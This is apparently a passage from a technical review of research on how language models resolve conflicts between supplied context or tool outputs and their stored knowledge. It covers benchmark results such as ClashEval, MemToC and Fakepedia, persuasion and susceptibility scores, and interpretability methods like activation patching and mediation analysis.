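| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o adopted correct context equally often, but GPT-4o adopted wrong context about twice as often as Claude Opus. A single rate covering both correct and wrong context would have hidden most of this difference. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

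### Persuasion and susceptibility

Counting answers misses smaller shifts in probability. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the model's whole distribution over answers. The persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ is

$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

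This is the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with this context and $p(a \mid q)$, which is the average of the answer probabilities over all the contexts under consideration. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score of those contexts:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q) = I(C;A \mid q) = H(A \mid q) - H(A \mid C,q).$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the context and the answer, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Susceptibility is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. It is zero if every context produces the same answer probabilities.

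Suppose the only possible answers about the bridge are "1889" and "1902", and the experimenter uses the true passage and the edited one equally often. In this invented example, the probability of "1889" is 0.90 with the true passage, 0.20 with the edited one and 0.60 with no passage. The average over the two passages is 0.55, so their persuasion scores are 0.29 and 0.26, and the question's susceptibility is 0.28. The true passage raises the probability of "1889" by 0.30 and the edited one lowers it by 0.40, so the mean causal effect of adding a passage is close to zero, at −0.05.

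Effects in opposite directions cancel in a mean causal effect but not in these scores, because the scores have no sign. However, a high persuasion score doesn't show which answer the context made more likely. A passage that led the model to an unrelated answer could score as high as one that led it to the answer the passage supports.

The persuasion score also uses a different baseline from the mean causal effect of supplying a passage. The causal effect is relative to the no-context run, while the persuasion score is relative to $p(a \mid q)$, an average that depends on which contexts the experimenter included. If a passage left the probability of "1889" at 0.60, it would have no effect relative to the no-context run, but its persuasion score would be above zero because the average is not 0.60.

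Du and colleagues applied the scores to six Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data. They used 122 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or official language, with 600 short contexts for each. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open-ended, and on 61 when they were yes/no. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when an entity and its answer often occurred together in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). To save computation, they used only the probability of the next token, which can fail to distinguish two answers that begin the same way.

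*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a later score that again accounts for direction, measuring how much closer the context brings the model to a chosen target answer. The simplest version is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it, which is an ordinary causal effect. For the edited bridge passage and the target "1902", it is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Another version gives partial credit for answers near the target, so a film review that moves a model's rating from 1 to 4 counts as most of the way to a target of 5. By this paper's score, contradictory information had more influence at the start or end of a context than in the middle, a pattern that the models' final answers did not show.

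### Wrong results from tools

A tool result often consists of a single value with little surrounding text. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, tested what models do when that value is wrong. They took 542 factual questions with short answers and controlled whether the tool returned the right answer or a plausible wrong one. Each model had first answered without the tool, so they knew which of the two sources was right in every case:

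| Model | Kept its correct answer against a wrong tool | Followed a correct tool when its own answer was wrong | Repeated the tool's answer when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 21% | 96% | 85% |

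The models mostly took the tool's answer whether or not it was right. The 70-billion-parameter model kept its correct answers slightly more often, but the team used a compressed version and ran it only once. They tested no proprietary models, and all five models in the table are from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current systems.

The no-tool answers were forced guesses, because the prompt did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. Varlamov and colleagues therefore call the figures in the first column an upper bound on how often models would keep a correct answer in ordinary use. But forced guesses could also push these figures down. The study counts a correct birth year as knowledge even if the model guessed it with little confidence, and it is reasonable for a model to abandon such a guess when a tool reports another year. Splitting the results by the model's confidence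 would show how much this matters.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected how often models kept their correct answers. Across three versions, a model's rate varied by 7 to 15 points, enough to change the order of the models. Qwen ranked highest under one version and lowest under another.

Making a model distrust its tools in general easily raises this rate. When warned that the tool might be unreliable, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its correct answers 13 percentage points more often but followed correct results 7 points less often. It also became 61 points less likely to withhold an answer when the tool returned an error. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Mistral, which kept its correct answers 42 points more often and followed correct results 28 points less often. Fine-tuning Gemma on examples of good answers improved both rates, raising the first by 17 points and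 the second by 6.

### Context compliance

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the term "context compliance" for cases in which retrieved text controls the answer even though it conflicts with what the model already knew. In one experiment, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception as the retrieved passage. The model answered 15.0% correctly. Establishing context compliance also requires running the questions without the passage. They acknowledge that they did not do this, so some of the errors may be misconceptions that the model already held.

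Their larger experiment does have a no-context run. Gemini 2.5 Flash altered the passages for 2,250 questions by swapping names, shifting dates, inserting contradictions or adding distracting evidence, and then answered the questions:

| Supplied context | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original passages | 84.9% |
| Altered passages | 63.0% |
| None | 44.7% |

The model scored 22 points lower with the altered passages than with the originals, but still 18 points higher than with no passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the alterations left other evidence for the right answer in the text. The 63.0% is a poor guide to how often the model resisted false information, because the model could sometimes get the right answer from the rest of the passage.

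With a longer prompt, the model had to write down both the answer implied by the passage and its own answer, then find the conflict and resolve it. Accuracy on altered passages rose to 78.1%, compared with 73.5% for a simple instruction to override the context when it conflicted with established facts. But on the original passages, the longer prompt lowered accuracy to 67.2%. It is odd that the model did better with false passages than with true ones, which suggests a problem in the scoring or in the alterations. The model also gave its "own" answer with the passage in view, so that answer is not a clean measure of memory.

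### Counterfactual medical evidence

The experiments above mostly used plausible false facts. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) also tried absurd ones in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They started from 203 questions that compare a medical treatment with an alternative, each with reports of randomized trials. They then replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. This produced 809 altered questions, which they gave to nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B. The models could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

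Adding the trial reports made models less likely to answer "uncertain", even when the reports described a toxic or absurd treatment. The models mostly gave the answers that the trials supported for the original treatment. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, replacing the treatment raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Larger models, models trained to reason and a medical model were no more sensitive to the change.

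Unlike *MemToC*, the experiment by Mo and colleagues tests whether a model's general knowledge leads it to question the evidence it is given. They changed the treatment in the question as well as in the evidence, so the model is unlikely to have a stored answer that competes with the supplied one. It has probably never encountered a trial of bowling balls for high blood pressure, but its general knowledge makes such a trial hard to believe.

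The models sometimes noticed that something was wrong but explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat material that was possibly absorbable or took up very little space. The models rarely expressed doubt explicitly even without the trial reports, and almost never did once the reports were in the prompt. In further tests on two small models, another model flagged implausible evidence before they answered. This made them somewhat more likely to notice the problem, but they still tended to accept the evidence.

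### Copying an answer and reasoning from a premise

In the tests with false answers, a model can follow the context by copying the answer it contains. The results are different when the model has to combine the supplied fact with something it already knows. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To reason to the answer, a model has to ignore its knowledge that Paris is in France but use its knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

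It helps to compare their three kinds of question by the answers that different strategies would produce:

| Question | Combining premise and memory | Copying the place in the premise | Using memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain | French |
| If Paris were in Italy, where would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Italy | France |
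| If New York were in Canada, where would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Canada | France |

The question about language is the only one on which each strategy gives a different answer. A model could answer the second question correctly by copying and the third by ignoring the premise, so a test needs a mixture of questions.

One set of tests asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 yes/no questions about causes. Accuracy was 90% to 100% when the premise agreed with what the models already knew. It fell to between 60% and 75% when the premise added something new. For example, the models were told that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and asked whether heavy rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted what the models knew, as with the claim that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

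Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on memory alone, but accuracy near 50% is not enough to show this. If a premise reverses the right answer, a model that always used memory would be wrong nearly every time, so a score of 50% suggests a mixture of strategies or guessing. They also report that responses switched between stored and supplied facts, which fits a mixture better. The standard prompt may have contributed to the use of stored facts by inviting the models to "extrapolate beyond the given context". A language model generated the chains of causes and effects, so some of the official answers may be debatable.

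Small transformers that the team trained from scratch had the opposite problem. When fine-tuned on hypothetical questions, these models quickly learned to repeat the entity in the premise and never did well when the premise was irrelevant. When the team instead mixed hypothetical questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100%, so a transformer can learn to combine the two sources, at least in this artificial setting.

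The difference in task probably explains much of the contrast with *MemToC*. A model can copy a tool's answer by finding a value of the right type and repeating it, but to reason from a false premise, it has to suppress one stored fact while using others closely related to it. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer from the context 61% of the time when its own answer was right, but it was near chance in separate tests of reasoning from a premise that contradicted its knowledge.

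A model that repeats a replaced fact may therefore still fail to draw the right conclusions from it. An experimenter can check for this by asking a question whose answer follows from the new fact but does not appear in the passage. For the edited bridge passage, one could ask whether trains were already crossing the bridge in 1895.

### Edited contexts and real ones

An edited passage can differ from real misinformation because the rest of the passage fits badly with the new fact or because the edit reads awkwardly. Longpre and colleagues rated 84% of their same-type substitutions as fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. Real misinformation also often comes with supporting details, and much of what a search engine returns is incomplete or only loosely related to the question.

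The way a false fact is presented also affects the results. Varlamov and colleagues put the same values in a retrieved-style passage instead of a tool result. Qwen repeated wrong values 35 points less often and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11 points less often, while the other three models showed no clear change. Llama also followed correct values 12 points less often, so it seems to have followed passages less in general. Qwen followed correct values 25 points less often, a smaller drop than for wrong ones.

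The choice of questions may matter even more. Gemma kept 9% of its correct answers in *MemToC*. On a separate set drawn from multiple-choice science questions, it kept 31% when the false information was in a passage and 67% when the prompt stated the false value directly. The two science figures come from small sets of different sizes (185 and 279 cases), so the difference between them may not be due to presentation alone. Still, Gemma's results vary so much that it would be unwise to quote any of them as its general tendency to resist false context.

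False text may also mislead the model that wrote it more than it misleads other models. Claude models answered 76% to 79% of questions correctly when given passages that Gemini had altered, while Gemini answered 63% correctly. Chen and colleagues think the alterations may not have transferred well to another family of models. The Claude models may also have already known more of the answers, and testing them without any context would help to separate these explanations.

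Pages that have gone out of date would be a useful addition to synthetic tests, because they contain false facts in their original setting and nobody has to edit them.

### When following a false context is correct

Longpre and colleagues want a model to answer from the passage instead of from what it learned in training, so their ideal model always gives the substitute answer. In *MemToC*, the ideal model rejects a wrong value when its own answer is right. A model that always repeats what it is given would therefore get the best possible memorization ratio, zero, in the first study and the worst possible retention rate in the second.

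The two standards suit different tasks. Nguyen, Du and colleagues point out that a summary of a news article should be faithful to the article, while a critique of its objectivity may require outside knowledge. If a user asks what would follow if Paris were in Italy, rejecting the premise defeats the purpose. If a company moved its office last month and the prompt mentions the move, the prompt is right and the model's memory is out of date.

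The medical questions are harder to judge. They begin with phrases such as "Given these studies", so a model that reports what the trials say has answered the literal question. The same answer could endanger a patient who asked whether to take the substance. Mo and colleagues argue that current models put too much weight on faithfulness, though they do not claim that models should always reject counterfactual evidence. Their results support this argument if the user wants medical advice, but are weaker evidence of a fault if the user only wants a summary of the trials.

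A replacement experiment can measure how often a model follows the context without establishing whether it should. To count a result as an error, the experimenter also has to specify the task in the prompt and know which source is right. The experimenter can then report separately how often the model follows correct context and wrong context, as *ClashEval* and *MemToC* do.

On factual questions, a model can also give both the context's answer and its own. Two annotators reviewed 100 conflicts from *MemToC* and generally preferred responses that pointed out the disagreement to ones that silently chose a source. In a separate check of 120 responses to wrong tool results, none pointed out the disagreement. If a response gave 1902 as the tool's answer and 1889 as the model's own, a scoring rule that only looked for "1902" would count it as following the context. The scoring therefore needs a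 separate category for responses that report both answers.

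## Experiments that intervene inside the model

Editing a passage can show that a model's answer depends on it, but not how the model got from the passage to the answer. Atlas, for example, answered "Milan" after a sentence saying only that Swedes had known of Milan since 1634. To trace such an answer to particular words in the passage and particular parts of the model, researchers change the model's internal states while it runs.

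A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the prompt and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) then processes each token's state separately. Both add their output to the old state instead of replacing it:

$$h_k^{(l)} = h_k^{(l-1)} + a_k^{(l)} + m_k^{(l)},$$

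where $h_k^{(l)}$ is the state of token $k$ after layer $l$, $a_k^{(l)}$ is the attention output and $m_k^{(l)}$ is the feed-forward output. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching needs three runs of the model. For the railway bridge, with invented numbers, they might go as follows:

1. In the clean run, the prompt contains the true passage, and the model answers "1889" with probability 0.90. The experimenter records every hidden state.
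2. In the corrupted run, the passage gives the year as 1902, and the probability of "1889" falls to 0.20.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one hidden state with its value from the clean run. The later layers compute from this mixture, and the probability of "1889" rises to 0.55.

The indirect effect of the state $h$ on the answer $y$ is

$$IE(h) = P_{\text{restored}}(y) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(y) = 0.55 - 0.20 = 0.35.$$

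Editing the passage lowered the probability by 0.70, so restoring this one state recovers half of the loss. Repeating the third run for every token and layer, and averaging over many prompts, shows which states matter. These effects are not comparable with those from a knowledge ablation, because the mediator here is a hidden state.

Vig and colleagues brought this kind of analysis to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. In 2022, Meng and colleagues adapted it as causal tracing, to find where a model recalls facts. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial states) of some tokens instead of changing a word, and the restored runs show which later states bring back the right answer.

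A typical prompt for causal tracing is "The Space Needle is located in the city of", with noise added to "The Space Needle". This prompt contains no supplied context, so anyone using the method to study context has to add some and decide which parts of the longer prompt to corrupt. The three main studies of 2023 and 2024 made different choices. All three used models that are now old, so their numbers are of historical interest, but later work still faces the same design problems.

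### Relevance and copying in Atlas

Farahani and Johansson carried out two tracing experiments on Atlas. They used about 1,250 questions, each with a one-sentence context built from a template such as "The capital of [country] is [city]". Farahani and Johansson measured the outcome as

$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{false answer})}{P(\text{true answer})},$$

so a rise in $Y$ is a shift towards the false answer.

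In the first experiment, Atlas processed a sentence containing the true city while states were copied in from a run with a false one. Almost all of the effect came from the tokens of the city's name. States at the country's name and the linking words had effects close to zero. This was inevitable in the early layers, because only the city had changed. The result in later layers is more informative, because the effect stayed at the city's tokens even though attention could have spread the information around the sentence.

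They then repeated the tracing while freezing either the feed-forward outputs or the attention outputs at their unpatched values. Freezing the feed-forward outputs greatly weakened the effect of the city's tokens, especially in the middle layers, while freezing the attention outputs made less difference. They suggest that the feed-forward layers convert the copied name into a form that the half of Atlas that writes the answer can use, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

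They also report a large statistical difference between questions on which Atlas switched to the false answer and those on which it did not. This adds little, because they grouped the questions by whether the answer changed and then compared how much it changed.

In the second experiment, the sentence always contained the false city. For the corrupted run, Farahani and Johansson added noise to either the country's name or the words expressing the relation, such as "the capital of". Leaving these words intact shifted Atlas towards the false city, and the country's name and the relation words contributed about equally. Tracing showed that their states mattered most in the early layers, while the city's tokens became more important later. They conclude that Atlas first evaluates whether the context is relevant and then copies the answer from it.

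This account fits Farahani and Johansson's opening examples, where Atlas copied "Milan" only if the sentence also mentioned Sweden. It also has some support beyond Atlas, because Van Dort and Heuss later found that a shared name drives citation in a Llama model. However, adding noise to a country's name could also reduce copying by making the sentence hard to process. Atlas was trained together with its own search component, and Farahani and Johansson say that models without such training may behave differently.

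### Fakepedia

Monea and colleagues wanted longer contexts that contradict what a model has learned. They started with 27,610 facts from Wikipedia and kept the 5,327 for which GPT2-XL's most likely completion was correct. For each fact, they picked the four false answers of the same type to which GPT2-XL gave the lowest probability. GPT-3.5 then wrote a paragraph presenting each false fact as true. Filtering left 6,090 paragraphs, including one that described iOS 8 as a revolutionary operating system from Nintendo. In a manual check of 100 paragraphs, 96 implied the intended false fact and not the true one.

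They first gave several models a choice between the true answer and the paragraph's answer. These are some of the rates at which the models chose the paragraph's answer:

| Model | Told to use only the paragraph | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22% | 1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 84% | 70% |
| Llama-2-70B | 90% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 1% |

GPT-4 Turbo's 1% on Fakepedia contrasts with *ClashEval*, where GPT-4o usually adopted wrong answers from the context. These are different models, and Fakepedia's false facts are deliberately implausible. A model that isn't told to rely on the paragraph can reasonably keep answering that Apple made iOS 8.

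Monea and colleagues ran the tracing on GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B. They replaced the subject's tokens with special tokens that carry no text, instead of adding noise, and restored several states at a time. They concluded that following the paragraph is more distributed than recalling a fact, with no small set of states accounting for most of the effect. They also found that a few feed-forward layers behave differently depending on whether the model follows the paragraph. A classifier given only these internal measurements can distinguish the two kinds of answer with 92.8% accuracy.

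The paragraphs could partly explain the first result. The one about iOS 8 mentions Nintendo six times, so the model can pick up the answer in several places, and restoring the states at any one of them may have little effect. The classifier could help flag answers that ignore the context, but its accuracy does not show that those feed-forward layers cause the model to ignore it. The layers could equally be responding to some other cause.

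### The subject token with and without a passage

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, asked whether a model still recalls a fact from memory when a passage supplies it. The team published a second version a few months later as *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024). They tested LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) on 1,209 factual prompts from the work on causal tracing. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote a short passage containing the answer exactly once.

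The experiments focused on the last token of the subject in the question, such as "Needle" in "The Space Needle". Earlier tracing without context had found large effects at this token, which researchers took as a sign that the model was recalling the fact from its weights. In the paper's first version, the average indirect effect of LLaMA-2's feed-forward layers at this token fell from 0.2 without a passage to 0.0375 with one, on a sample of 50 prompts. The second version reports larger falls, by a factor of about 10 for LLaMA-2 and 35 for Phi-2. Both versions conclude that models take a "shortcut" through the passage and make minimal use of memory.

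The team supported this with a different intervention, attention knockout, which stops the prompt's last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. When the passage was present, blocking attention to the question's subject lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5%. The comparison figures are unreliable because two sources disagree about what they measure. Ghosh and colleagues report that the same intervention without a passage lowers the probability by 20% in LLaMA-2 and 25% in Phi-2, but Wadhwa and colleagues give those figures for blocking attention to the answer's tokens inside the passage.

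### Does a smaller effect mean that memory is unused?

The largest problem with the conclusion is that the two conditions used different corruptions. Without a passage, the team added noise only to the subject. With a passage, they added noise to the subject and the entire passage. The following invented numbers show how much this could matter:

| Prompt | Tokens with noise | Clean | Corrupted | Subject state restored | Indirect effect |
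|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Subject | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Passage and question | Subject and passage | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Passage and question | Subject | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The first two rows match the team's design and show a fivefold fall, close to the one in the first version. But in the second row, the model must use the restored state while the prompt still contains a whole passage of noise. That noise could prevent recall even if the model normally recalls the fact when the passage is intact. A useful control would put an irrelevant passage of the same length before the question and add noise to both that passage and the subject. If the effect of the subject fell just as far, the availability of the answer in the passage would not explain the fall.

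Adding noise only to the subject in both conditions would also fail to show whether the model is recalling the fact. In the last row, the passage still supplies the answer after the subject is corrupted, so the probability falls by only 0.04 and restoring the state can recover no more than that. The indirect effect would therefore be small whether or not the model was also recalling the fact. The same limit makes deleting the Paris passage look harmless. Dividing the indirect effect by the total loss would remove the limit, but the result would be very noisy when the loss is as small as 0.04.

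Memory could also affect the answer through other tokens. The passage presumably names the Space Needle too, and the model might recall Seattle there instead of at the question's subject. Tracing the question's subject would miss this, and so would a knockout that cuts off only that token. Memory might also make the model more likely to give the passage's answer, without any recall at the question's subject.

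The experiments suggest that these two models depend less on one token of the question when a passage contains the answer, but they are much weaker evidence about memory as a whole. The answer in every passage agreed with the fact the prompt asked for, so the final answers could not show whether they came from the passage or from memory. The models in *MemToC* sometimes kept a correct remembered answer when a tool returned a wrong one, so memory can affect an answer even when the prompt contains a different one.

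### Interactions between components

In the bridge example, the experimenter put a clean state into a corrupted run. The reverse is also possible, by putting the corrupted state into the clean run. Suppose this lowers the probability of "1889" from 0.90 to 0.80. The four runs are then:

| | Everything else from the true passage | Everything else from the edited passage |
|---|---|---|
| State from the true passage | 0.90 | 0.55 |
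| State from the edited passage | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The state's effect is 0.35 in the right-hand column and only 0.10 in the left-hand one. Other states in the clean run probably carry the same information, so removing this one has less effect.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this difference follows from the definitions of mediation analysis. They call the clean prompt $a$ and the corrupted prompt $a'$, and write $M$ for the component being patched. Restoring a clean state in the corrupted run, which they call denoising, gives the pure indirect effect:

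$$PIE = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

Corrupting a state in the clean run, or noising, gives what they call the natural indirect effect:

$$NIE = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = PIE + INT.$$

This is the total indirect effect under a different name. $INT$ is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model. It is calculated from the four runs in the same way as the interaction between a question and a passage. For the bridge it is 0.90 − 0.55 − 0.80 + 0.20 = −0.25, and adding this to 0.35 gives the 0.10 in the left-hand column.

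Such interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so information about the prompt can always reach later layers by going around the patched component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this other route the bypass. The later layers then process the sum of the two in a nonlinear way, so the effect of one part depends on the other. They express the interaction as

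$$INT = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves the bypass, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction disappears if either part stays still or if the later computation is a straight-line function of its input.

The interaction should therefore be small when two prompts differ by one word, but it can be large when they differ a lot. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking attention heads by each effect and correlating the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was about 0.51 on two tasks with larger differences, and fell as low as 0.15 and 0.10 on those tasks in larger versions of GPT-2. On those two tasks, which heads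 appear important depends largely on the direction of patching.

In one of these tasks, the model completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to". The right completion is "Anna", the name that appears only once. The outcome is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Earlier research had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that carries out the task, including "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the output. Restoring one of them, head 9 in layer 9, widened the gap by 2.575 in corrupted runs, the largest effect of any head. But corrupting the same head in clean runs narrowed the gap by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. The interaction was −2.281.

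The interactions can also involve groups of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues split all 144 heads into the 26 in the circuit and the 118 outside it. Ablating the circuit (here, replacing its outputs with those from the corrupted prompt) lowered the score gap by 4.75. Ablating only the outside heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects simply added up, ablating everything would lower it by 6.19, but the actual fall was 3.68:

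$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68.$$

Ablating all the heads therefore did less damage than ablating only the circuit. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is working, but push the model towards the wrong name when it isn't. Measuring either group alone would not show this.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against patching in the direction that leaves out the interaction. Some heads in the circuit detect that a name has occurred twice and pass that information on. Their pure effect is close to zero because the corrupted sentences contain three different names, so there is no repetition to detect. Almost all of their contribution is interaction, and a ranking by pure effects therefore leaves out nearly all of them. Choosing a corrupted sentence more similar to the original makes the interaction small, but some of these heads are then missing from both the ranking by pure effects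 and the ranking that includes the interaction.

They propose measuring and reporting the interaction rather than trying to eliminate it. A small interaction suggests that a component's effect does not depend much on the state of the rest of the model, so a single number is a fair summary. A large one means the effect may vary with the prompt, and ranking components one at a time may miss important ones. The sign of the interaction can give a clue to the component's role, since name movers tended to have negative interactions and the repetition detectors positive ones. However, only a search over combinations of components is guaranteed to find every interaction, and an exhaustive search is infeasible for a large model. The clues about roles also come from an unusually well-understood circuit in a model from 2019, and they may be much harder to interpret in a model where each head does several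 jobs.

The paper bears directly on the studies above, although it does not study supplied context. Restoring states, as causal tracing does, measures pure effects, which miss components that only work together with others. The subject token in the question may be one such component. If it helps the model find the matching name in the passage, as the results on Atlas suggest, then restoring it cannot do much while noise covers the passage. Running the patch in both directions would have helped test this.

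The formula also suggests that replacing one word in a passage, as Farahani and Johansson did, usually involves smaller interactions than adding noise to the whole passage.

### Apparent compensation after an ablation

When researchers ablate one component of a model, other components often seem to compensate, and the model still gives the same answer. This effect, called self-repair, could easily mislead a study of context use. Someone who disabled the attention heads that attend to the passage might see the same answer and conclude that those heads were unimportant.

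Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components oppose the answer even before any ablation, in proportion to the strength of a signal from an earlier component. In their account, ablating the earlier component weakens both its signal and the opposition, and nothing new takes over.

They tested this by asking four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two. They then measured how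 much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. In an invented example with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$, the component contributes −1.0 in the normal model, +0.5 at the halfway point and +2.0 when the core has the opposite value. These three values fit a single linear relationship, but someone who compared only the first and last would think that the component had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

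Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others reasonably well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might also fit. They selected components whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among all components could be very different. They tested only true/false verdicts and gave the models no passages.

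Their point about ordinary ablations applies more widely. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. The halfway point is 3, so setting the neuron to zero does not remove the difference between the statements. It corresponds to $\lambda = -3$, well past the value for the false statement. Choosing the right replacement value inside a model is therefore as hard as choosing the right replacement for a deleted passage, since neither a zero nor a "No documents found" notice is neutral.

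Some backup heads seem to compensate for ablated heads. In the task with names, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found one whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the name movers. But three others that earlier research had classed as backups had about the same effect with or without the ablation, which is a reason to measure a supposed backup under both conditions. If a model gives the same answer after the heads that read a passage are ablated, that alone does not show that it has fallen back on memory.

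### Weakening and redirecting memory

The tracing studies above follow the prompt's influence through the model. An experimenter can also leave the passage unchanged and interfere with the model's recall of stored facts. Feed-forward layers are the natural target, because earlier work linked them to stored facts and Monea and colleagues found that a few of them behaved differently when a model ignored the passage. The experimenter could scale down the output of those layers and count how often the model then follows the passage.

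A rise in that count would show that the layers help keep the model from following the passage. To argue that they do so by supplying remembered facts, the experimenter would also need to show that accuracy falls on questions without a passage but not on passages about invented facts, and that scaling down other layers by the same amount has less effect. The check with invented facts is especially important because feed-forward layers do more than store facts. In Atlas they seemed to carry the copied answer, so suppressing them could damage the use of context as well as memory.

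Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Parameters to Answers* that the strength of the intervention matters here too. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" without any context, and compared the model's state at the end of this question with its state at the end of the same question about another country, such as China. They then subtracted the parts of the difference that represented the continents themselves, which left a direction that separated a question about Kenya from one about China.

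They edited the state along this direction at layer 32 of 36. Deletion moved it to the midpoint between the two countries, and reversal moved it to the other country's side. They measured how much the right continent's advantage over the wrong one shrank in the answer, and how much closer the state at layer 36 was to the wrong continent. From each effect they subtracted the largest average effect of eight random edits of the same size. The brackets show 95% intervals:

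| Edit | Effect on the answer | Effect on the continent represented at layer 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.4 (1.7 to 3.0) | 1,103 (−62 to 2,134) |
| Reversal | 7.2 (5.4 to 8.6) | 6,271 (3,408 to 8,771) |

The two columns use different units. Both edits affected the answer, but only reversal clearly affected the later representation of the continent. Wei and colleagues conclude that the direction can steer what the model recalls, but that they have not shown recall requires it.

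This reading is careful, but the results for deletion and reversal are closer than the different conclusions imply. The interval for deletion only just includes zero, and reversal moves the state twice as far. In a later analysis of the same data, deletion at layers 28 to 31 did affect the represented continent, though this is weaker evidence because those layers were not chosen in advance. Researchers might have concluded that the direction plays no part in recall if they had used only deletion at layer 32, or overstated its role if they had used only reversal.

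The model still preferred the correct continent in all 96 cases after deletion, and it switched in 15 after reversal. Replacing the whole state with the one from the question about the other country switched all 96 answers, but this also transfers whatever the model has already recalled about that country.

The direction distinguished the two countries at every layer, but editing it detectably affected the answer only at layers 28 to 36. Finding information in a hidden state is therefore poor evidence that the model is using it there. The same is true of supplied context, since a model's states probably contain traces of a passage whether or not the answer depends on it.

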